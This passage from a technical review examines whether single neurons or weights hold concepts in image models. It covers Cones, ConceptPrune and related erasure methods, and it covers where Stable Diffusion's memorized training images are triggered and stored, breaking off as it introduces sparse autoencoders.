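A drop in the probability of "horse" is therefore weak evidence for a horse neuron unless the rest of the output stays intact. The GPT-J captions meet this condition fairly well, since they remain fluent even without 6,400 neurons. But LLaVA produced gibberish when Pan and colleagues disturbed the neurons for "branches", so that result is weak evidence that those neurons are specific to the word.

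High activity can also lead researchers to the wrong neurons. Lu and colleagues found LLaVA's critical units by activation strength alone, averaged over photographs of all ten objects. A search for the neurons most active on horse photographs might return the same units, although they are just as active on photographs of cups.

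## Weights tied to concepts in text-to-image diffusion models

Most "concept neurons" reported in diffusion models are weight neurons, which are single entries of a weight matrix. Researchers link these weights to a concept using gradients or the inputs the weights multiply, then set them to zero and examine the images the model generates.

The two main methods, Cones and ConceptPrune, both delete chosen weights. Cones does this to make a particular subject appear, such as the user's own cat, while ConceptPrune does it to make a concept disappear, such as parachutes or the style of Van Gogh.

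### How Cones chooses weights

*Cones* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) starts from the practical task of getting Stable Diffusion to draw a particular subject in new scenes, given a few photographs of it, usually three to five. The prompt refers to the subject by an identifier and a category, as in "a V* cat", where V* stands for a token so rare that it has almost no prior meaning for the model.

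The concept-implanting loss measures how badly the model does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\omega_t \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(X_t, t, c) - X \rVert^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\omega_t \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(x^{pr}_t, t, c^{pr}) - x^{pr} \rVert^2\bigr]$$

In the first term, $X$ is a photograph of the subject, $X_t$ is the same photograph with noise added, $c$ is the prompt with the identifier, and $\hat{x}_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the clean picture. The factor $\omega_t$ weights each noise level. The second term does the same for pictures $x^{pr}$ of other members of the category with their own prompts $c^{pr}$, and $\lambda$ weights this term. Without the second term, the model might draw every cat to look like the one in the photographs.

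Liu and colleagues look for weights that lower this loss when they shrink. If we shrink a weight $\theta$ by a small fraction $\delta$, the loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{con}\bigl((1-\delta)\theta\bigr) \approx \mathcal{L}_{con}(\theta) - \delta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{con}}{\partial \theta}$$

so it falls whenever

$$\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{con}}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

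If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, their product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.01. If the weight is −0.5 and the gradient is the same, the product is −0.1, and shrinking the weight toward zero raises the loss. The researchers consider only shrinking because it stops at zero, whereas a weight could grow without limit.

Applied as stated, this criterion would select far too many weights, since the product could easily be positive for half of them. It also describes only a tiny change in a weight, while the method deletes the weight. The researchers therefore add up the product at many points as the weight shrinks and require the total to exceed a threshold.

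The method gives every weight a multiplier that starts at 1, runs 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the multipliers, and sets to zero the weights whose multipliers have dropped far enough. The remaining weights keep their original values, but choosing which weights to zero is still a form of training on the subject's photographs.

### Why deleting weights makes the subject appear

The search covers the key and value matrices in the attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each entry of a key or value is a weighted sum of inputs, so deleting a weight removes one term from a sum. For example, the terms in one entry of the identifier token's value might be 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5, while drawing the subject's markings requires 0.9. Deleting the weight that produces the −0.4 raises the entry to 0.9, even though none of the three weights stores information about the subject.

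After the deletion, the attention map for the identifier shows the subject's outline, and the subject appears in the picture. On average, the method deletes 1.32% of the attention-layer weights per subject. Liu and colleagues also trained the selected weights to new values instead of setting them to zero. They tried full precision, half precision and only four possible values, and the pictures looked about as good as with zeros. For single subjects, similarity to the photographs was 0.725, compared with 0.731 for DreamBooth, a method that retrains the whole model.

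To combine several subjects, the researchers joined their lists and deleted every weight that appeared on any of them. After they did this for a cat and a wooden pot, the model drew both when the prompt contained both identifiers. To improve the pictures, they selected again from the joint list, using the sum of the subjects' losses. This worked for up to four subjects, such as a woman, earrings, sunglasses and a lake. Four subjects required deleting 7.01% of the weights. Similarity to the photographs in that case was 0.653, compared with 0.597 for DreamBooth and 0.632 for Custom Diffusion, which trains key and value weights.

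In one layer, only 2.42% of the weights selected for the cat or the pot were selected for both. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps the two subjects well separated. But short lists rarely overlap anyway, and if each list contained a random 1.32% of the weights, about 0.7% of the selected weights would be on both. The model's ability to produce both subjects with the joint list is better evidence that the two sets of deletions don't interfere much.

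The choice of weights is also far from unique. When the researchers selected weights for the cat and the pot together from the start, only 53.27% of those weights were also in the joint list, yet they worked about as well.

Cones doesn't show where the original model stored the subject, and the method doesn't require the model to have stored it at all. If the selected weights had stored the cat, deleting them should have made the cat harder to draw. The information about the cat comes from the photographs and is stored in the list of positions to delete, which takes up 1.43 megabytes per subject. To find where a model stores something it can already draw, researchers have to look for weights whose deletion stops the model from drawing it.

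### How ConceptPrune scores a weight

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) looked for weights tied to concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its U-Net has 16 feed-forward layers, each with two weight matrices. The method searches the second matrix in each layer, $W$, whose entry $W_{ij}$ connects hidden unit $j$ to output $i$.

The researchers run the model on pairs of prompts, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", or "a parachute in a garden" and "a garden". Both prompts in a pair start from the same noise. At each denoising step, every weight gets the score

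$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert h_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of unit $j$'s squared activations over all prompts and image positions. The rule comes from Wanda, a method for making language models smaller, which deletes the weights with the lowest scores because the network can best do without them. ConceptPrune deletes weights with high scores.

To be selected at a given step, a weight must rank among the top 2% of its row on the prompts with the concept, and its score must be higher on those prompts than on the prompts without the concept. (The 2% applies to styles and objects.) Suppose two weights in a row both rank in the top 2%:

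| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Norm of its input with the concept | 2 | 6 |
| Norm of its input without the concept | 3 | 1 |
| Score with the concept | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Score without the concept | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The method selects weight B but not weight A. It then deletes every weight it selected at any of about the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. If the norm of A's input at another of these early steps is 4 with the concept and still 3 without it, A scores 3.2 with the concept and 2.4 without it, so the method deletes A too.

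A weight's size doesn't affect the comparison between the two sets of prompts, because $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both scores. A weight passes that comparison exactly when its hidden unit is more active with the concept. The ranking within the row then determines which of that unit's connections are important enough to delete. ConceptPrune is therefore closer to methods for finding selective units than the term "weight neuron" suggests. The score also ignores a weight's sign, so it can't distinguish a weight that helps draw the concept from one that works against it.

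Chavhan and colleagues also tried deleting the weights that score lower with the concept than without it. In their examples, this removed the object from the picture and left the Van Gogh style in place. They show only a few pictures, but this is a useful control because it suggests that the effect depends on which weights they delete, not just on deleting important ones.

### What ConceptPrune removes and what it damages

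For each of five painters, the researchers generated pictures from 50 prompts that named the painter and a painting. The average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell from 42.1 to 26.9. A ruined picture would also score low, so the effect on other pictures matters. On ordinary COCO captions, the damage was noticeable but far from a general breakdown, with FID rising from 14.5 to 16.9 and CLIP similarity falling from 31.3 to 29.9.

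In a test on objects, each of ten ImageNet classes was erased in turn, and an image classifier labelled 500 pictures per class. The classifier recognised the erased class in 1.8% of its pictures on average, and the remaining classes in about 80% of theirs.

The deleted weights make up less than 3% of the feed-forward weights searched and about 0.12% of all the weights in the model. This share partly reflects the researchers' limit of 2% per row at each step, but the result still shows that deleting so few weights is enough. Deleting them seems to have a more complete effect than ablating the tree units in the church GAN, which removed about half of the tree pixels, though a classifier result and a pixel count are different measures.

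An outside test was less favourable. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, compared ConceptPrune with their own method, CAD-Erase, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier recognised, first for the erased class and then for the other classes:

| Erased class | Original, erased class | ConceptPrune, erased class | CAD-Erase, erased class | Original, other classes | ConceptPrune, other classes | CAD-Erase, other classes |
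|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 93.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 76.4% | 62.0% | 71.9% |
| French horn | 98.6% | 7.4% | 4.4% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 70.9% |
| Church | 76.2% | 21.0% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 65.0% | 73.5% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 36.8% | 0.2% | 78.1% | 68.3% | 67.7% |

ConceptPrune nearly eliminated the dogs but left more than a third of the gas pumps recognisable, and it lowered scores for the other classes by 10 to 14 percentage points. Differences in the model version or settings may explain part of the gap between these results and those of Chavhan and colleagues. Even so, some concepts seem much easier to separate from the rest than others.

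### Weights that hold a concept back

CAD-Erase takes the sign of a weight into account. For a measure $J$ of how well the model generates a concept, each weight gets the score

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

which estimates how much $J$ would fall if the researchers deleted the weight. It is the same kind of estimate as the attribution score for GPT-J's neurons, applied to a weight instead of an activation. To erase parachutes, Nguyen and colleagues let $J$ be the distance between the noise the model predicts for "parachute" and the noise it predicts for an empty prompt. Deleting the weights with the highest scores brings the two predictions together, so the model responds to "parachute" as if the prompt were blank.

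Some weights have negative scores, so deleting them should make the concept more likely to appear. Nguyen and colleagues use these weights in a companion method, CAD-Amplify, where $J$ is the negative of the model's usual training loss on pictures of the concept. A negative score therefore means that the weight times the gradient of the loss is positive, which is the criterion in Cones.

This resolves the apparent contradiction between Cones and ConceptPrune. The "concept neurons" in Cones are weights that work against the subject, whereas the ones ConceptPrune looks for are supposed to help produce the concept. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish their method from Cones because theirs strengthens concepts the model already has and Cones adds new ones, but both methods choose weights by the same sign.

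They also propose that a small number of weights hold each concept, so deleting these weights removes the concept without affecting others. Their results support the claim that deletion removes the concept, but the other classes also lost 4 to 10 points in the table above. Even if deletion affected only the target concept, that would not prove that the weights stored it. Nguyen and colleagues mention work on language models in which researchers changed stored facts by editing layers that causal tests had not identified as important. A successful edit shows that the chosen weights can control a concept, but other weights might control it equally well.

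### Weights that serve several concepts

The damage to other pictures suggests that many of the selected weights affect more than one concept. Chavhan and colleagues found that erasing the English springer also removed a few related dog breeds. They also deleted the weights that scored higher for "a man" than for "a woman", or the other way round. Across 35 professions, this reversed the person's apparent gender in 87% of cases, but sometimes the person vanished from the picture. Some of those weights presumably help draw people of any gender.

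Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, identify concept neurons as the five channels per layer whose activity changes most when another method erases the concept. They decided not to delete these channels because each may also control something general, such as colour or material. Instead, they give every weight a multiplier, train the multipliers until the concept disappears, and round each one to 0 or 1. This selects weights by their effect on the concept rather than by a correlation with it. However, the training objective rewards only erasure, so a selected weight may still serve other concepts.

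Shared weights become a bigger problem when researchers erase several concepts at once. *Forget-It-All* (2026) reports that deleting every selected weight produced poor images, and that sparing a small portion of the weights that weren't specific to any concept made them much better. It also reports that deleting weights worked best in the second feed-forward matrix, the one ConceptPrune uses.

The set of weights selected for a concept can also change while the model is being edited. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) selects weights by how strongly they affect the CLIPScore between a generated picture and the name of the concept. The selected set changed after every step of fine-tuning the model to forget a concept, so the paper's method, TRuST, reselects the weights at each step. If the weights were a fixed store for the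 concept, we would expect the set to be more stable.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that thoroughly erasing a concept inevitably harms related concepts, because their representations overlap. On this view, a better score could not fix ConceptPrune's loss of dog breeds.

In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the harm. Their "neurons" are SAE features, each of which has a direction in the model's activation space. If two directions are not at right angles, removing one feature also changes the measured strength of the other. They remove the features for an unwanted concept, find the harmless features that change most, and subtract only the part of the unwanted direction that is at right angles to all of these. In a test on nudity, a detector's count of exposed or sensitive body parts fell from 646 to 5, while the CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed,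 from 31.34 to 31.33. But COCO captions mostly describe everyday scenes, so this score is a weak test of harm to closely related concepts.

A concept's absence from a model's ordinary pictures doesn't prove that the model has lost it. Yang and colleagues found that supposedly erased concepts can reappear, and they conclude that the knowledge may be hidden rather than removed.

### Direction and size

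ConceptPrune treats larger weights as more important, other things being equal. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) questions how much size matters. The study changed the key and value matrices in cross-attention in three ways and had the model draw a cat each time. It calls a whole column of these matrices a neuron. A column is a list of weights, so it has a length and a direction.

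| Change to the key and value matrices | What stays the same | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every weight | Direction of each column | Barely any change to the cat |
| Rotate all columns together by a small amount | Lengths, and the angles between columns | The cat clearly turns into something else |
| Rotate each column separately | Lengths only | The whole picture deteriorates |

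Sun and colleagues conclude that a concept depends mainly on the columns' directions, and that picture quality depends on the angles between them. Rotating all the columns together can change the meaning because the queries from the image don't change. The keys keep their relative positions but match different queries, and the values pass information to later layers in a different direction.

This is consistent with the finding that deleting a few weights can erase a concept, because halving a whole matrix preserves the proportions between its weights, while deleting some of them changes those proportions. For example, take a column with two weights, 3 and 4. Halving both gives 1.5 and 2, so the column is half as long but points the same way. Deleting the first weight gives 0 and 4, which shortens the column from 5 to 4 and turns it by about 37 degrees.

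The experiment suggests that a weight's importance depends on its relation to the other weights in its column, which makes it harder to say that one weight holds a concept by itself. But Sun and colleagues call it a toy experiment, and it covers only one concept in a few pictures. It also used cross-attention matrices, whereas ConceptPrune deletes feed-forward weights, so it doesn't directly test ConceptPrune's score.

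Their erasure method provides stronger support. It multiplies the key and value matrices by a rotation that moves the unwanted concept towards a substitute while moving other concepts as little as possible. It deletes no weights and leaves every column's length unchanged. When the target was "cat", CLIP's accuracy in recognising the generated cats fell from 98.93% to 0.15%, while its accuracy for nine other classes of animals and vehicles stayed at about 98.7%. Averaged over five targets, accuracy was 4.61% for the erased class and 98.68% for the others.

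A model can therefore lose a concept without losing any particular weight. The other classes in this test were broad, such as ships and frogs, so the result doesn't show whether the rotation would also remove lynxes or lions. In the researchers' examples, the approach also worked on certain embedding layers of FLUX, a newer transformer-based generator that has no separate cross-attention layers.

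### Mapping links between concepts

If concepts share weights, how much they share might show which concepts a model associates with each other. Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) use this idea in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* to study and reduce stereotypes in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They draw a graph in which each node is a concept, such as "nurse", "male nurse" or "female nurse", and each link has a strength.

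For each concept, the researchers generate a picture and compute its CLIPScore with the concept's name, as in TRuST. They then calculate how sensitive this score is to each weight in the query, key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. But they don't compare concepts weight by weight. They average the sensitivities within each attention head and keep only the heads that are more than two standard deviations above the mean. The result is a vector $\mathbf{g}_r(c)$ for each concept $c$ and each type of matrix $r$, with one entry per head. The strength of the link between two concepts is the average cosine similarity of their vectors:

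$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{r \in \{k,q,v\}} \cos\bigl(\mathbf{g}_r(c_i),\, \mathbf{g}_r(c_j)\bigr)$$

The researchers build a separate graph for the text encoder, based on the similarity of its vectors for the concepts' names. In this graph, "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", and the researchers report a similar bias in the denoiser's graph.

The averaging makes this graph much coarser than a comparison of individual weights. If the same head is the only one that passes the cut-off for two concepts, their similarity is 1, even if they depend on entirely different weights inside it. The method also uses absolute sensitivities, so a head can link two concepts even if a change that strengthens one weakens the other. The links show that two concepts are sensitive to the same parts of the network, but not that they share stored information.

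To reduce a bias, the researchers specify a graph in which "nurse" is equally close to "male nurse" and "female nurse". They first train the text encoder until its graph matches this target, and then train the denoiser's cross-attention weights, while penalising changes to the two gendered concepts. Training only the text encoder often produced pictures without a nurse, presumably because the denoiser had learned to work with the old vectors. Training the denoiser as well fixed this. The picture a diffusion model draws for a word therefore depends on how the text encoder and denoiser work together, so searching only the denoiser's weights can miss part of the cause.

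They tested the method on nurses, doctors, firefighters and receptionists, with 500 pictures of each. A classifier sorted the faces into two genders, three age groups and four racial groups. The fairness discrepancy measures how far the resulting shares are from equal:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\bar{p}_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average predicted probability of group $i$ and $K$ is the number of groups.

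| Fairness discrepancy (lower is better) | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Best of six earlier methods | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.175 |
| Concept graphs | 0.032 | 0.054 | 0.043 |

With two genders, a discrepancy of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.032 to about 52 to 48. The improvement over earlier methods is clearest for race. The generated images stayed close to the original model's, with a CLIP similarity of 0.91 to 0.95.

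Changing the graph changed the pictures, so the graph must capture something that affects what the model draws. It is less clear that shared weights are the reason, because training towards the target graph changes the cross-attention weights in many ways at once. A comparison with another measure of similarity would show whether this particular graph matters.

The edits also spread to concepts that Mansi and colleagues had not trained. When they moved two concepts closer to a third in the graph, four related concepts also moved closer to it, by 0.15 to 0.22 in the denoiser's graph. The researchers therefore advise anyone auditing an edited model to check neighbouring concepts.

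## Whether memorized training images sit in a few neurons

Stable Diffusion reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their original captions, whichever random noise it starts from. Researchers can switch off a few neurons, run the caption again and measure whether the output still matches the original image. It is harder to check whether a model has lost the concept of a cat, because no one can list every picture that should count as a cat. Researchers also have a practical reason to look for the neurons behind memorized images, because the copied pictures may be private or under copyright.

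### Exact copies and templates

In verbatim memorization, the output matches the training image almost pixel for pixel with every random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise). In template memorization, the model repeats all or part of the training image's composition but varies some details. For example, it may draw the same phone case in the same position with a different pattern.

The usual measure of copying is SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). A network trained to recognise copied images turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of two pictures. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 500 prompts known to cause copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They classed a prompt as "verbatim" if any of its ten pictures scored above 0.7 against the training image, and as "template" otherwise.

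Under this rule, "template" covers everything that isn't a close copy. SSCD is also a poor measure of template copying because it compares whole images. For template prompts, the median similarity to the training image was only 0.04 even before any intervention, so success is easy to measure only for verbatim prompts.

### How NeMo finds the neurons

Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, NeMo, searches the value layers of cross-attention, through which the prompt reaches the image. It needs a quick test for copying, since generating finished pictures after every change would take too long. NeMo therefore runs only the first denoising step and computes

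$$\delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_T, T, y) - x_T$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, $y$ the prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's noise prediction. For an ordinary prompt, $\delta$ varies with the starting noise. For a memorized prompt, it already resembles the final picture and hardly varies. NeMo computes $\delta$ for ten seeds and compares the results in pairs with SSIM, a standard score for the structural similarity of two images. It treats the prompt as memorized if the highest score is at least 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the mean for ordinary prompts.

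The next step looks for unusually active neurons. For each neuron $i$, NeMo computes

$$z_i(y) = \frac{a_i(y) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $a_i(y)$ is the neuron's absolute activation averaged over the prompt's tokens, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of this number for ordinary prompts. If a neuron averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an activation of 0.5 gives $z = 6$. NeMo sets every neuron with $|z|$ above 5 to zero and repeats the test for copying. If the prompt still counts as memorized, it lowers the cut-off by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and tries again.

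This produces too many candidates, so NeMo then turns one layer's candidates back on at a time, and later one neuron at a time, while keeping the rest off. If the copying doesn't return, it drops those neurons from the list. Without this step, the median list had 26.5 neurons for verbatim prompts and 674.5 for template prompts.

The final list can depend on the order of these tests. Suppose the model copies an image only when neurons A and B are both active. NeMo turns A back on while B is off, the copying doesn't return, and NeMo drops A from the list. It then turns B back on, the copying returns, and B stays on the list. If it had started with B, the list would contain only A. So when the list has one neuron, switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, but the copying may also depend on other neurons.

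### Four neurons for a typical verbatim image

The final lists had a median of 4 neurons for verbatim prompts and 21 for template prompts. For verbatim prompts, switching off the listed neurons lowered the generated images' median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. With the listed neurons off, the images matched their prompts about as well as before and varied from seed to seed.

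The list contained a single neuron for 28 verbatim prompts and at most five neurons for two thirds of all verbatim prompts. Template memorization was spread across more neurons. For about a third of the template prompts, the list contained 50 or more, and in a few cases the copying continued even with more than 100 neurons switched off.

As in the captioning experiments, the random neurons may have been mostly inactive, but the reactivation step partly makes up for this weakness. It shortened the median list for verbatim prompts from 26.5 neurons to 4, so most of the unusually active neurons were not needed.

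Some neurons appeared on the lists for many images. In the first value layer, neuron 25 was involved in copying several pictures of people and neuron 221 in copying several podcast covers. Together they accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. A neuron that helps to copy many portraits can't determine on its own which one appears, so it behaves more like a unit for a category than a store for one photograph.

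*Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) found such sharing among weight neurons too. The researchers scored feed-forward weights by the same rule as ConceptPrune, but compared memorized prompts with an empty prompt. The weights selected for ten different groups of ten memorized prompts overlapped strongly, and deleting the selected weights reduced copying. Each selection contained less than 1% of the weights, but the researchers' cut-off guaranteed this. Because the comparison was with an empty prompt, some of the selected weights may also respond to any text.

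### The same images from other inputs

The five researchers who developed NeMo later questioned their own result, working with a sixth. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pruning had removed the images or only stopped the captions from producing them. Its test, DoRI, gives the pruned model other text embeddings, which have the same format as the text encoder's output but needn't correspond to any sentence. An image counts as copied if at least one of ten generated pictures has an SSCD score above 0.7.

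| Images and model | Copied from the original caption | Copied from other text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim images, after NeMo's pruning | 20% | 99% |
| Verbatim images, after pruning feed-forward weights | 0% | 72% |
| Images that were not memorized, no pruning | 0% | 0% |

The control in the last row is essential because a text embedding contains 59,136 numbers and could in principle steer the model to almost any picture. The control holds only when the search effort is limited. A more detailed version of the test gave 2% instead of 0%, and a search with much more effort could also reproduce ordinary photographs. The result therefore shows that memorized images remain far easier to reach than other images after pruning. They were also easier to reach than pictures the model itself had generated from ordinary captions.

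After applying NeMo five times, each time to newly found embeddings, Kowalczuk and colleagues could still recover 99% of the memorized images. Deleting 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1% reduced that share to 1%, but the model's ordinary pictures became much worse, with FID rising from 16.9 to 37.3.

For template images, the researchers compared only the foregrounds, which is a fairer test than comparing whole pictures. After NeMo's pruning, none of the foregrounds generated from the original captions counted as copies, but 35% of those generated from other embeddings did, compared with 7% for images that were not memorized.

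### One image, different activations

If a few neurons stored an image, we would expect them to be active whenever the model draws it. Kowalczuk and colleagues collected 100 embeddings that all produced the same memorized image. These embeddings were even farther apart than random ones. For each layer $l$, the researchers measured how much the activations $a_l$ differed, on average, between two of the embeddings:

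$$D_l = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lVert a_l(y_i) - a_l(y_j) \rVert_2$$

They compared this average with the same average for 100 captions of different memorized images. The two were similar, even though all the inputs behind the first average led to the same picture.

This is hardly surprising in the value layers, because their activations are a linear function of the embedding, so embeddings that are far apart will usually produce activations that are far apart. The rest of the U-Net is more informative, and it showed a similar pattern. However, the measurements covered only the first denoising step, and the activations might become more alike as the image forms.

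A second test compared the weights that each pruning method selects for different embeddings of the same image. For the feed-forward method, the IoU of two selections was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the researchers counted a layer as perfect agreement if NeMo selected nothing there, as happened in three of the seven layers. More importantly, selections for the same image overlapped about as much as selections for different images, so the selections are not specific to an image.

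The two methods also differ in the depth of the layers they select from. NeMo selects mostly from the first value layer, whereas the feed-forward method selects weights in every layer it searches. Some difference is inevitable because they examine different kinds of layer. Still, both largely stop the original captions from producing copies, so copying can be interrupted in more than one place.

However, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that memorized images produce "spiky" activity concentrated on a few neurons, in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other kinds of diffusion model. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that many different embeddings may lead the model to the same spiky state. This would reconcile the findings, but only if the activations become similar at some point, which the measurements at the first step don't show. Even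 if only a few neurons are highly active, the information needed to draw the image may be spread over the many weights that act on their output.

### A few attention heads

Each head in a cross-attention layer has its own share of the value neurons. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by how much the prompt changes its attention pattern:

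$$S = 1 - \cos(A^c, A^u)$$

where $A^c$ is the head's attention map with the prompt and $A^u$ its map with an empty prompt. For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four of 16 cross-attention layers scored much higher than the rest. Switching off the top three heads in each of these four layers greatly reduced copying. Three random heads per layer had a moderate effect, and the three lowest-scoring heads had almost none.

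The selected heads contained 61% of NeMo's neurons on average, and 77% in the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three random heads would contain 37.5% of a layer's neurons. The overlap in the first four layers is therefore about twice what we would expect by chance, and the two methods use different signals. But three heads in the first layer contain 120 neurons, so the selected heads give a much coarser location than NeMo's lists.

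Lian and colleagues also tried a milder change, which removes only the part of a head's output that depends on the prompt. In the first four layers, this lowered the average SSCD score from 0.51 to 0.16 and the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt from 0.30 to 0.26. In the other 12 layers together, it lowered them to 0.22 and 0.19. The later layers therefore appear to matter for copying too, but changing them reduces the picture's fit with the prompt more. The researchers suggest that the early layers set the subject and layout, and the later ones refine them.

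### Copying that starts in the padding

The signal that leads to a copy can be traced back even further, to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 always receives 77 embeddings. If the prompt is shorter, the encoder fills the remaining positions by repeating the token that marks the end of the text. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, replaced some of the embeddings of memorized prompts with zeros and compared the new pictures with the model's original output:

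| Embeddings set to zero | Similarity to the original output (SSCD) |
|---|---|
| The prompt's own tokens | 0.42 |
| The end-of-text token | 0.95 |
| The padding | 0.07 |

The prompt still matters, because the encoder puts its meaning into the end-of-text embedding. The padding then supplies dozens of near-copies of it, so zeroing the original embedding changes little. When Kim and No filled the empty positions with exclamation marks instead, the similarity fell to 0.14, so they could stop most of the copying without changing any neurons in the image generator.

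If NeMo averages a neuron's activation over all 77 token positions, the average for a short prompt mostly reflects the neuron's response to padding rather than to a particular word. A 20-token prompt, for example, leaves 55 of those positions as padding.

The end-of-text token may play different roles in verbatim and template memorization. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) found that the token receives unusually high attention for verbatim prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not for template prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Since the two sets of prompts were tested on different models, the difference may be due to the model rather than the kind of memorization.

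### A local trigger and a distributed image

These findings are compatible if we distinguish the part of the computation through which an input triggers the copying from the weights that store the information needed to draw the image. Hintersdorf and colleagues had already made this distinction in 2024, when they wrote that the neurons they identified trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net, such as the convolutional layers, carry it out.

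By a rough count, a single value neuron's output is far too small to contain an image, though the neuron could help select one. Stable Diffusion generates a compressed image of 16,384 numbers, while a value neuron outputs one number for each of 77 tokens.

A local trigger would also explain why NeMo stops the captions from reproducing memorized images while the other embeddings still can. The first value layer has 320 neurons. If a caption's signal depends on four of them, switching those four off blocks the caption, but a different embedding can send a similar signal through the other 316. If the four neurons had stored the image, other embeddings should not have brought it back so easily.

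It is harder to show that the storage is distributed. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested pruning only in the layers where the existing methods search, and they acknowledge that memorization might be local in self-attention or convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off convolutional neurons did not stop the copying, but this doesn't rule out storage in a small set of weights they didn't test.

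Kowalczuk and colleagues removed the images by retraining all of the model's weights, after which other embeddings recovered only 2% of them. Training small add-on matrices instead did not work. They take this as support for distributed storage. But retraining the whole model could remove an image wherever it was stored, so its success is weak evidence about where the images were stored.

Blocking the trigger may be enough for a service that accepts only written prompts. Zhao and colleagues take this approach and accept that the memorized information may remain in the weights. Blocking the trigger offers less protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then supply other embeddings.

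### Dependence on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, because it has the largest public list of memorized prompts. Kim and No report that only 86 of the list's 500 prompts are labeled as producing exact copies of the matching training image. Some of the others copy an image only with certain seeds, or copy a different image from the one listed. Kowalczuk and colleagues, using an SSCD cut-off of 0.7, count 112 verbatim images. By that count, NeMo traced a quarter of the verbatim prompts to one neuron.

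Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated their main test on a smaller set of images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had clearly memorized. After NeMo's pruning, the model still reproduced 6% of them from the original captions and all of them from other embeddings. So pruning fails on version 2.0 as well as version 1.4, although the two models have similar designs.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely copies training images exactly. Researchers often attribute this to the removal of duplicate images from the training data, but Kim and No attribute it mainly to padding that no longer repeats the end-of-text token. Version 2.1 differs from 1.4 in its training data, text encoder and padding, so comparing the two can't show which change was responsible.

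Lian and colleagues found that only 32 of the 500 prompts led Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, to produce a picture with an SSCD score above 0.30, a much weaker standard than 0.7. The prompts came from tests of earlier models, so Stable Diffusion 3 may have memorized other images that nobody has looked for. Researchers can avoid this problem by making a model memorize chosen images. Lian and colleagues did this by training version 1.4 for 500 passes over 2,500 COCO pictures, and suppressing the high-scoring heads reduced copying in that model too. Doing the same with newer models would give researchers a known set of memorized images on which to repeat both NeMo and DoRI.

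## Single neurons compared with learned features and whole components

The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* compared a network's own units only with random directions. Researchers now often search for better directions with sparse autoencoders, which need no labelled pictures.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads a vector $x$ of activations and rewrites it as a much longer list $z$ in which only a few entries differ from zero. Each entry is an SAE feature. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, use a version that has this form, apart from the exact placement of the constants:

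$$z = \mathrm{Top}_k(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

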